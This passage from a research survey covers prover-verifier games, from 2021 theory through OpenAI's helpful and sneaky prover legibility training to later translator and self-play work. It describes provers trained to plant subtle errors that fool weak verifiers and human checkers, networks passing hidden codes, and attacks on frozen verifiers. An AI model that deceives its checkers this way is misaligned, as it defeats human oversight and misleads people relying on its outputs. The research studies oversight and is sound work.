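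The trivial verifier appears in every game where the verifier sees the instance before choosing its weights. If the right answer to that instance is yes, the verifier can pick weights that always output yes. It then has zero loss without using the prover's message, but it will fail on the next instance whose answer is no. Making the verifier weaker doesn't prevent this, because a constant answer is the easiest rule for any network to compute. Ordinary training mostly avoids the problem by fitting the weights to many examples before the network is used on new ones.

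The theorems behind the table assume that the verifier can choose at least one complete and sound rule. They address whether play leads to such a rule, but don't establish that one exists for a given task and network. Anil and colleagues note that their main results don't depend on any assumptions from complexity theory. The theory supplies the standard of success, and the proofs are short arguments about which player would gain by changing its strategy.

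### A prover that moves first hides the truth

The failure is less obvious when the prover moves first, the verifier moves second, and the instance appears last, but a one-bit example shows it. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the question be whether x is 1. The verifier can't see x. The prover can send either x itself or a blank, so it can send 1 only when x is 1, and the message 1 works as a proof.

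Suppose the prover commits to always sending x. The verifier learns to rely on the messages and gives the right answer a probability of, say, 99%. When x is 1, the prover's loss is 0.01. When x is 0, the verifier gives yes a probability of 1%, and the prover's loss is 4.61. The prover's average loss is 2.31.

Now suppose the prover commits to always sending the blank. The verifier learns nothing from it and can do no better than 50%, so the prover's loss is 0.69 whatever x is. A prover that moves first therefore hides the truth. (The proof of this result, Theorem 1, uses a verifier that is completely certain when it sees x. The prover's loss from honesty is then infinite, compared with one bit, or 0.69 nats, from silence.)

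Partial honesty doesn't help the prover either. If the prover sends the message 1 in half the cases where x is 1, and a blank otherwise, a blank means x is 1 with probability one third. Even if the verifier fully trusts the message 1, the prover's average loss is about 0.82.

This follows from the shape of the logarithm. Once the verifier has adapted to the prover, the probability q that it gives to yes must average one half, because half the answers are yes. The prover's loss, −log q, is convex, so its average is lowest when q is always one half. Any message that carries information moves q and raises that average. For example, if the prover sends proofs of true claims, the verifier becomes more suspicious of blank messages, and the prover loses more from that suspicion when claims are false than it gains from the proofs.

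Anil and colleagues call this failure flood-the-zone, after the disinformation tactic of putting out so much falsehood that people can't tell what is true.

### A verifier that moves first

The result changes if the verifier commits first. Suppose it commits to assigning yes a 99% probability when the message is 1 and a 1% probability otherwise. The prover's average losses are then as follows.

| Prover's behaviour | Verifier adapts afterwards | Verifier has already committed |
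|---|---|---|
| Always sends x | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Always sends a blank | 0.69 | 4.61 |

The prover's payoff from honesty is the same in both games, but its payoff from silence is lower when the verifier has already committed, because the verifier will not become more lenient towards blank messages. The prover's best response is then to prove every true claim.

Theorem 2 extends this to any problem where a complete and sound rule is available, as long as the instance appears after the verifier has moved. Half of the proof shows that a good protocol is an equilibrium. The verifier has no loss, so it can't do better by changing its strategy. The prover can't either, because it already convinces the verifier of every true claim and can't convince it of any false one.

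The other half shows that nothing else is an equilibrium. Suppose the verifier sometimes uses a rule that is incomplete or unsound. If the rule is incomplete, it rejects some true claim whatever the prover sends, so the verifier incurs a loss. If the rule is unsound, some message makes it accept a false claim. A prover playing its best response will find that message, and the verifier again incurs a loss. Since the verifier could avoid all loss by switching to the complete and sound rule, the flawed rule can't be part of an equilibrium.

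The argument depends on the prover always finding the best reply. A trained prover may overlook a message that would fool the verifier, and then nothing pushes the verifier to correct the weakness. Hammond and Adam-Day later showed that the theorem's equivalence also breaks down once the verifier may err with some probability. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) still kept the verifier-first order for language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, and proved a similar theorem under looser assumptions about the losses.

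The example uses 99% instead of certainty because if the verifier gave blanks a probability of exactly zero, the prover would have an infinite loss whenever x was 0. Its average loss would then be infinite whatever it did when x was 1, so it would have no reason to prove true claims. Giving blanks a small nonzero probability restores the incentive. Letting the prover move after it sees the instance also works, because it then has to consider only that instance.

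### Simultaneous play

When both players move at once and the instance appears afterwards, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, for the same reasons as before (Theorem 3). The converse is false. In the one-bit game, suppose the verifier answers 50% to everything and the prover always sends a blank. This is an equilibrium, because the prover can't gain by sending proofs that the verifier ignores, and the verifier can't gain by reading blank messages. They would have to change together to do better, which is why Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem.

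The experiments nevertheless used this version. Finding a verifier-leading equilibrium directly requires working out how the prover's best response changes with small changes in the verifier's weights, which often takes too much computation. But every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so one can search for a Nash equilibrium and then test whether it is also verifier-leading.

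Some of their training tricks make the bad equilibrium less likely. Before the game starts, they briefly train the prover to solve the problem on its own, so that its first messages are related to the right answer and the verifier can benefit from using them. They also give the verifier several learning steps for each of the prover's, which helps keep it from ignoring the messages early on.

### Training borrowed from generative adversarial networks

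By 2021, researchers had years of experience with training two competing networks in alternation. The method goes back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator G turns random noise z into, for example, an image of a digit. A discriminator D receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from a collection of real ones. The discriminator tries to raise, and the generator to lower, the value

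V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Training alternates between k steps for the discriminator and one for the generator, so that the discriminator stays close to its best reply.

The prover's loss in the 2021 game has the same form as a loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend for the generator. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's samples so confidently that log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat, which gives the generator very little gradient to learn from. They therefore train the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a strong gradient when the discriminator rejects its samples. The prover likewise minimizes −log p_v(1 | x, z), so it learns most from the claims the verifier rejects, including false ones.

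However, the two games should end differently. The ideal generator produces images that nobody can distinguish from real ones, so the discriminator outputs one half for everything. Nothing stops a good enough network from producing such images. In a prover-verifier game, a verifier that always outputs one half has learned nothing. The prover can't force this outcome on a verifier that has a sound rule, because a false claim has no valid proof.

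Goodfellow and colleagues prove that their procedure converges if the networks have unlimited capacity and each update changes the generator's distribution directly. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that such results don't carry over to practice, because they depend on convexity, which doesn't hold when training adjusts the weights of deep networks. The 2021 game has the same gap between theory and practice. Anil and colleagues' proof that gradient descent finds the right protocol covers only the one-bit problem, with each player reduced to a short list of probabilities.

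The proof of Theorem 4 shows how the order of play affects training. Let a be the probability that the prover sends 1 when x is 1, and b the probability that it sends 0 when x is 0. The verifier learns much faster than the prover, so it always gives its best reply to the current a and b. The prover treats this reply as fixed. Sending 1 convinces the verifier more than sending a blank, and sending 0 convinces it less, so a rises and b falls. Eventually a reaches 1, and the prover proves every true claim. A blank can then only mean that x is 0, so the verifier rejects it.

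Theorem 5 covers a prover that leads and so anticipates that each proof it sends will make the verifier trust blanks less. This reverses the slope for a, and both a and b fall to zero, which leaves only blanks. The same losses and gradient method therefore lead to opposite results, and the good result depends on a prover that doesn't anticipate how the verifier will learn from it.

### Networks that select evidence for other networks

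Interpretability research, which studies how to make the workings of neural networks understandable to people, had already produced games in which one network selects evidence and another evaluates it. These games belong to a branch called selective rationalisation, which looks for the parts of an input that account for a prediction.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used reviews of beers. A generator selects a few words from a review, and an encoder predicts the reviewer's ratings from those words alone. Both networks minimise the same cost,

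‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|,

where x is the review, y holds the ratings, and z_t is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the error of the prediction. The others penalise long selections and selections made of scattered words. Nobody told the generator which words mattered. Yet for ratings of a beer's appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model based on attention weights.

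In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out that in a purely cooperative game of this kind, a generator that can guess the rating may pass it on in code. For example, it could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The encoder would then predict perfectly from words that don't explain the rating. One review in their paper says a cloudy beer looks "like swamp water", and a cooperative model selected a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice.

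To fix this, they added an adversary, a third network that tries to predict the rating from the words the generator left out. The generator learns to make this network fail, so it has to select the real evidence. The full model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the same review.

The game in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, by Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), is even closer to the 2021 game. In a game for the label "positive", one generator selects words from positive reviews and another selects words from negative ones. Both learn to select words that a discriminator will classify as coming from a positive review, while the discriminator learns to tell the two generators' selections apart. The losses are modelled on those of generative adversarial networks.

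A code based on punctuation no longer works, because if the honest generator marked positive reviews by selecting a comma, the dishonest one could do the same. But the dishonest generator can't select a word that the review doesn't contain, so the honest one does best with words that are common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones. Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case where words occur independently. Similarly, the message 1 in the one-bit game is convincing because it is unavailable when the claim is false.

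In the implementation, a single network serves as both generators for a given verdict, and the true label determines its role. Kirchner and colleagues later gave a language model two roles in a similar way.

Chang and colleagues thus already had a network that argues for a fixed verdict, true or not, and a judge that learns to resist that network. Anil and colleagues, who discuss these games as related work, added the requirement that the verifier withstand every possible prover, and worked out which order of play can meet it. At least the adversarial training of a judge was therefore available in 2021 from research that had not started from interactive proofs or debate.

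### Two toy tasks

Anil and colleagues tried their game on two small tasks. The first is the one-bit problem, which they call the binary erasure channel after a standard information theory model in which each bit arrives intact or erased. The prover chooses among 16 tokens, all except 0 and 1 serve as blanks, and the verifier sees only the chosen token. The verifier took five learning steps for each one the prover took. After about 400 iterations, the verifier had learned to output yes for token 1 and no for every other token.

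The second task, FindThePlus, uses images of 10 by 10 red and blue pixels. Each contains exactly one plus sign, three pixels wide and three high, and the task is to identify its colour. The prover, which always argues for blue in the paper's illustrations, sees the whole image and sends a message of 32 numbers. The verifier can see only parts of the image and uses the message to decide where to look. The numbers had no assigned meaning, but in the game they came to encode a position. When there was a blue plus, the prover sent its location, and the verifier looked there and accepted. Otherwise, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

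High accuracy during training would not show that the verifier checks proofs. It might have learned to rely on some habit in the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer, and a different prover might lack that habit. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier after training and attacked it in two ways. In the first, they kept training the prover, for 500 more steps on the first task. In the second, they dropped the prover and used a powerful optimiser to make the message for each input as convincing as possible. The attacks correspond to the two orders of play in which Theorem 2 holds, with the prover moving before or after the instance appears.

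For comparison, they also trained a pair of networks on each task collaboratively, so that the prover always argued for the right answer.

| Task | Training | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, prover optimised | False claims rejected, messages optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary erasure channel | Game | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Binary erasure channel | Collaborative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
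| FindThePlus | Game | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| FindThePlus | Collaborative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's tables label the figures for false claims as precision, but the captions label them as specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Only specificity makes sense for the collaborative verifiers, because a verifier that accepts every claim when half are true has a precision of 0.5, not 0.0.

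The collaborative verifiers accepted every false claim under attack, as expected from the loophole in cooperative rationalisation. Two networks that are always rewarded for the same answer can settle on any code, such as token 7 meaning yes, and their training never penalises the verifier for accepting token 7 when x is 0. Training against a prover that sometimes argues for false claims removes such codes. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the adversarial part of the game is necessary, though a collaborative baseline is easy to beat.

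The FindThePlus results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so Anil and colleagues reported its best performance against optimised messages, in the best of four runs. Someone who could not run the attack would not know when to stop training. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a proof of soundness. On the erasure channel, trying all 16 tokens would show whether any of them fools the verifier, but a message of 32 numbers cannot be tested exhaustively, and Anil and colleagues concede that hard-to-find false proofs might exist.

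Both are toy tasks, small enough that the erasure-channel experiments ran on a laptop and FindThePlus ran on one graphics card. A programmer could write either verifier by hand. The experimenters also weakened the verifiers artificially by hiding all or part of the input from them, whereas the verifier in complexity theory sees the whole input and lacks only computing power. Anil and colleagues point out that problems such as satisfiability would limit the verifier naturally, but they ran no experiments on them. They also did not try a task for which nobody yet knows how to check an answer, and the verifier learned from correct labels throughout.

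## Helpful and sneaky provers: legibility training for language models

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied Anil and colleagues' game, previously tested on toy tasks, to language models that solve grade-school maths problems. The prover writes a step-by-step solution, and a much smaller language model judges whether it is right. They wanted to know whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. A small model is a convenient substitute for a person because it can judge far more solutions and experimenters can vary how much weaker it is than the prover.

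They first trained a prover without a verifier. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from a numerical reward, and rewarded only right final answers. The prover's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended with the right number.

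OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, illustrates the training with one problem. In it, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45.

### From classifying inputs to judging solutions

The 2021 prover always argued that the answer was yes. Shawna's problem has many possible answers, so the 2024 prover picks one and argues for it, and the verifier scores the whole solution. This verifier reads the full problem, unlike the 2021 verifiers, and is weak only because it is a small model.

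For a problem x, let π(x) be the prover's solution and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions:

- **completeness:** for every x, π(x) has the right answer and v(x, π(x)) = 1;
- **soundness:** for every prover π′ from the same model family as π, and every x, if π′(x) has a wrong answer, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

A model family here means models of a certain size and architecture, trained with certain algorithms. The verifier has to withstand only the kind of model whose answers it will judge, not every possible prover. The closest concept in complexity theory is an argument, a proof system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers can usually derive this soundness by assuming that some computation is hard, but no such assumption protects a trained verifier.

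A program marks a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one. A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning therefore counts as correct, and the verifier learns to accept it. In the 2021 method, only the verifier's loss used the known answers, but here the prover's reward uses them too. This method can't be trained on questions whose answers nobody knows. Legibility learned on maths might carry over to such questions, but the experiments used a single dataset and didn't test this.

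Under the 2024 theorem, a verifier-leading equilibrium exists exactly when the completeness and soundness conditions hold. The theorem assumes that the model family contains every possible function from problems to solutions, which removes the restriction that made the new definition practical. Like the 2021 theorems, it also assumes that a complete and sound verifier is available, so it doesn't show that a small model can be one.

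### One round of training

The prover and verifier both belong to the GPT-4 family and start with light training on mathematical text. The training problems come from GSM, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. The prover trains on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

1. The experimenters collect solutions to the verifier's problems. In the first round, called round 0, the untrained prover writes all of them. In later rounds, provers from earlier rounds supply a share. Each prover contributes as many correct solutions as incorrect ones.
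2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. For a correct solution z⁺ and an incorrect one z⁻ to the same problem, training raises log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)), where V is the verifier's raw score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A small penalty on V² keeps the scores centred on zero.
3. The verifier stays fixed while the prover learns by reinforcement. Half the time, the prompt asks the prover for a clear solution (the helpful role). The other half, it also tells the prover to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and not to point it out (the sneaky role).
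4. In the main experiment, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's right ones. Samples from the new prover then go into the mixture for the next verifier.

Both models return to their starting weights before each round, and only the collection of solutions carries over, so a trick that worked in one round becomes training material for the next verifier. In OpenAI's example, the sneaky prover's solution after round 1 correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then miscalculates 5 times 9 as 36. By round 3, the prover multiplies correctly but misreads the problem, multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75.

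The 2024 verifier learns only from the prover's replies to earlier verifiers, whereas a true leader would anticipate the prover's best reply. The hope is that enough rounds will lead to the same result. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

### A reward that breaks the theorem's conditions

Let q be 1 if the prover has done what its role requires, meaning a right answer for the helpful role or a wrong one for the sneaky role, and 0 otherwise. The theorem needs a reward r(v, q) that satisfies two conditions:

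r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂;

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

A solution that fulfils the prover's role must always receive a higher reward than one that doesn't, however convincing the latter is. Among solutions that fulfil the role, more convincing ones must receive a higher reward. The *correctness-gated convincingness* reward follows these conditions closely. It equals the verifier's score V when the solution fulfils the role (q = 1) and −2, which is lower than practically any score, when it doesn't (q = 0).

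The reward that worked best, *signed relative convincingness*, breaks the first condition. It uses V′, a solution's score minus the average score of the batch that the same prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the role is fulfilled and −V′ when it isn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 regardless of the answer.

Suppose a batch contains four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The two rewards would be as follows.

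| Score | Answer | Gated reward, helpful | Gated reward, sneaky | Signed reward, helpful | Signed reward, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | Wrong | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Right | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The signed reward penalizes the helpful prover more for a correct but unconvincing answer (a score of 0) than for a wrong but convincing one (a score of 1).

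This helped. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slow to learn to make them convincing. It should have needed more training steps to fool the verifier in each successive round, but the number fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated reward leads the two roles to write in different styles. Almost all helpful solutions are right and almost all sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier that recognises the style can sort them without checking any maths. Training such a verifier further doesn't make it harder to fool. To test the idea, they trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Under the signed reward, its accuracy fell from almost perfect at the end of the first round to little better than chance in the last. Under the gated reward, the two roles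 stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

That fits the explanation but isn't conclusive. The experimenters tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the signed reward and reused it for the gated reward, which might have done better with a mixture tuned for it.

### Steps with and without a counterpart in proof theory

| Part of the method | Counterpart in proof theory |
|---|---|
| A weak verifier judges a single message from a strong prover | The definition of NP |
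| Helpful role | The cooperative prover in the definition of completeness |
| Sneaky role | The hostile prover in the definition of soundness |
| Soundness against one model family | Arguments, though the match is loose |
| The verifier's rule comes before the prover's reply | The order in the definition of soundness |
| The verifier learns from the tricks of earlier rounds | None |
| Signed relative convincingness | None |
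| The verifier must not be too capable | None |
| Solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check | None |

The last two rows even go against what the theory would usually suggest. A verifier with more computing power can always run a weaker verifier's program, so extra power never makes a proof system worse. Soundness is a property of one particular verifier, so a proof that nothing fools verifier v gives no assurance about a person, who may overlook different mistakes. Only experiments can support these two parts of the method.

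### Verifier size and separate attacks

Kirchner and colleagues measured a verifier's size by the compute used to pretrain it. They tested verifiers ranging from one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to the same amount as the prover. Training went similarly for verifiers with between one thousandth and about one sixtieth of the prover's compute.

Training with the smallest verifier became unstable and produced weak provers. One answered the problem about Shawna's father with a long preamble on "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid $385. With a verifier as large as the prover, the provers were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, while the sneaky prover may be able to predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. Both explanations are conjectures, and poorly chosen training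 settings could also be responsible.

Within the working range, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find a convincing wrong solution. But the helpful and sneaky provers were one network with two prompts, so training for the helpful role might have limited performance in the sneaky one. The experimenters therefore trained separate sneaky-only provers against verifiers from five rounds, using three rewards: the signed one, the gated one, and the verifier's score alone.

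For the first two rewards, an attack succeeded once 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. For the third, it succeeded once the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. After round 0, a verifier with one hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack for 8,000 training steps. A verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4, though attacks generally took longer to succeed in later rounds.

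The verifiers also got better at picking out correct solutions. When a verifier scored equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to a problem, its highest-scored solution was more often right in later rounds.

These results show good resistance to attack but fall well short of soundness. They measure how much training it takes to fool the verifier. None of the attackers could inspect the verifier's weights, for example, and attacks that use a network's weights have broken many other networks. Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks "far from complete".

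### Forty-five seconds per solution

In the main human test, 75 paid contractors had at most 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether they had judged correctly. The solutions came from the untrained prover, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from the prover trained only for correctness at two stages of its training. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each source. Excluding four contractors who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgments.

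The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on its highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They became faster and more accurate from round to round on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover solved considerably more problems than the untrained prover, and its solutions were about as easy to judge.

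This is the most important result, because the training never rewarded the prover for satisfying people. But it depends on the time limit. Training for correctness alone made solutions longer, and someone with 45 seconds will do worse on a longer text even if every line is clear, so the test can't separate clarity from brevity. The test also left out problems that a prover always solved or never solved, about a third in each round.

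The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which 10 contractors had a minute for each solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. They spotted fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed because the contractors may have learned or grown tired. Practice would have raised their accuracy over time, but fatigue alone could have caused the decline. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning.

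GPT-4's ratings are further evidence that the sneaky prover became subtler. When asked to rate small portions of each sneaky solution, GPT-4 still found a bad portion in later rounds, but it rated the rest as increasingly sound. In one late example, two flatmates are splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution makes one error, dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. The other steps follow logically, so it buys four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate 100 dollars instead of 75.

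If the pilot's result is real, it is a problem for relying on people to check outputs. Kirchner and colleagues call outputs legible if people accept the correct ones and are not fooled by similar-looking incorrect ones. The main test measures the first condition well but gives little evidence about the second, because its wrong solutions were a helpful prover's honest mistakes. Only the pilot used solutions written to deceive, and people did worse on them as training went on. The verifier could learn from each new trick, but the contractors got no feedback.

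The pilot is also the only human test of training without the helpful and sneaky roles. In that variant, the prover's sole reward was the verifier's score, and the verifier still learned from right and wrong samples. The verifiers became harder to fool in some respects, but people were no better at judging the solutions. This suggests that the two roles matter for legibility to people, but the evidence is inconclusive because the pilot had only ten contractors and a doubtful design.

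### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI states that legibility training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness did, which would mean that the prover started at around 40%.

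Interactive proofs have no such tax, because the prover can find the answer by any method and then write the proof. The 2024 prover has to use the same text to find the answer and to convince the verifier, and the best text for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

Kirchner and colleagues therefore think they may have overestimated the legibility tax. One model could reason freely, and a second could turn the result into a readable solution. They add that this division could be safer, because training a model's reasoning to look convincing could teach the model to hide its intentions there. Two other features of the experiment may have widened the gap. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, perhaps because the helpful and sneaky provers shared weights. The prover trained only for correctness could have stopped training earlier, when it was less accurate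 but its solutions were easier to read.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried the two-model version. They first train a *solver* only to get answers right, then freeze it. A *translator* reads the solver's working and writes a solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator tries to make the solver's answer convincing. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

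This called for a new definition of completeness, because the 2024 version requires the prover to get every problem right, which confuses correctness with checkability. A model can get some problems wrong and still write checkable solutions to the others. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct. They prove that the verifier-leading equilibria of their game are those in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

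As in 2024, the reward used in the experiments differs from the one in the theorem. Under the theorem's reward, the faithful translator should argue as convincingly as it can even when the solver is wrong. In the experiments, a convincing translation of a wrong answer earns a negative reward. This change makes sense because the faithful translator would otherwise learn to deceive the verifier on every problem the solver gets wrong, but the theorem doesn't cover the changed reward.

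Their solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. They trained the models on 16,000 grade-school maths problems, half for each side, and tested them on another 1,024. They also trained an ordinary prover-verifier game for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
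| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. However, the prompt for the faithful role includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so accuracy could hardly have fallen much. Whether the translations are easier to check is a more interesting question, but Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

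One example gives reason for caution, because it shows that a solution can become shorter without becoming easier to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that 42 books went out on the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 on the second, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which solution is right. This is a single example, however, and may be unrepresentative.

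The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. In Kim and Lee's version of that game, the prover gained only about a quarter as much over the untrained model as the solver did, compared with half in the 2024 experiment. Their version differed from that experiment in its models, learning algorithm and verifier loss, and it gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. Most importantly, its prover could not reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator was given the solver's full working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of the gap. An ordinary prover that could reason first might have a much smaller legibility tax, but they leave testing this to future work.

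### Provers and verifiers trained together since 2024

Several later projects train a model that writes solutions together with one that checks them, mostly to improve reasoning rather than to help human readers. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the 2024 game, and it cites both that game and the loss of accuracy that came with it. A "sneaky generator" changes one correct step of a solution into a wrong one, and a critic tries to detect the error. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1. *SPC* has no helpful prover because its aim is to train the critic.

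Known final answers don't reveal whether a single step is wrong, so the training uses an indirect test. Another model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. After two rounds of this game, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The critic also improved other models' results on maths problems by flagging steps to abandon and retry. The sneaky-prover part of the 2024 method is therefore useful for training critics even when legibility isn't a goal.

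*RL Tango* (2025) trains a generator and a verifier together by reinforcement learning. The verifier is trained only on its judgment of the final outcome, yet it gradually learns to judge individual steps as well. The paper also describes how the verifier can collapse early in training, when most of the generator's solutions are wrong and the verifier gets mainly negative examples. The balanced samples used in 2024 avoid this problem.

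*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking its own solutions makes it about as good at solving problems as ordinary training does, with better reasoning. If this holds up, a model can learn to check solutions without losing accuracy. But the verifier here is the same model as the prover, not a weaker one, so the setup differs from the one in which the legibility tax was found.

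No developer appears to have announced that a released model was trained with helpful and sneaky provers. The nearest case is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its training alternates between improving the verifier and using the verifier to improve the generator, much like the training rounds in the 2024 method. It also uses extra verification compute to label proofs that are hard to check, which gives the verifier new training examples without human annotation. This addresses the 2024 method's need for known answers. The paper does not list a prover trained to deceive among its four contributions, and its stated goal is AI that can do research mathematics.

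Some evidence suggests that the problem Kirchner and colleagues set out to fix also occurs in released models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave weaker models increasingly long opening portions of each piece and recorded how often they then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, solving 81% of the problems, but its reasoning ranked eleventh in usefulness to the weaker models. Across all 12 models, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39.

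Kimi-K2-Thinking is one exception to the pattern, since it tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, but ranked first in usefulness. The measure uses only reasoning that led to correct answers, and no model in the study was trying to deceive another. It therefore gives some evidence about whether a weaker model can follow a stronger one's reasoning, but not about whether the weaker model would notice a well-hidden mistake.

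## More rounds and more provers: learned interactive proofs

In the 2021 and 2024 games, the verifier reads one message and gives a verdict. It can't ask follow-up questions or compare two provers' answers, the abilities that let interactive proofs go beyond NP. Hammond and Adam-Day restore both. They treat the 2021 game as one protocol in a large family, work out what the equilibria of several protocols guarantee, and train networks to play them.

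In their running example, a powerful model writes computer programs, and a weaker, trusted model has to decide whether each program does what its description asks. The description is in ordinary language, and they assume that nobody can practically turn it into the formal specification that standard verification tools need. The verifier therefore has to learn to check programs from examples labelled right or wrong.

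### One game, many protocols

Hammond and Adam-Day define a *messaging game* by its players, its channels, and a rule for who speaks in each channel at each turn. Players see only the messages in their own channels. Everyone sees the problem at the start, and the game ends when a verifier gives its verdict. Four conditions make this a prover-verifier game:

- the verifier that decides wants to give the right answer;
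- the verifiers can't solve the problem without useful messages from a prover;
- any prover could solve it alone;
- the provers' goals differ at least partly from the verifiers'.

Changing the channels and the order of speaking produces different protocols. With ideal players, each protocol reaches a particular complexity class.

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Messages, including the verdict | Class |
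|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message (the 2021 game) | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, opposed | 1 | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2, opposed | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof, separated provers | 2, same goal | 1 | Many | NEXP |
| Zero-knowledge version, one prover | 1 | 3 | Many | PSPACE |
| Zero-knowledge version, separated provers | 2, same goal | 3 | Many | NEXP |

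MA is like NP, except that the verifier may use randomness to check the prover's single message. NP is contained in MA, MA in PSPACE, and PSPACE in NEXP, though nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP. "Ideal players" are provers with unlimited computing power and verifiers that run in polynomial time, whose play has reached equilibrium.

The version with separated provers uses the arrangement that Ben-Or and colleagues introduced in 1988, but its verifier is learned instead of programmed. The provers may agree on a plan and share random numbers before the questions start.

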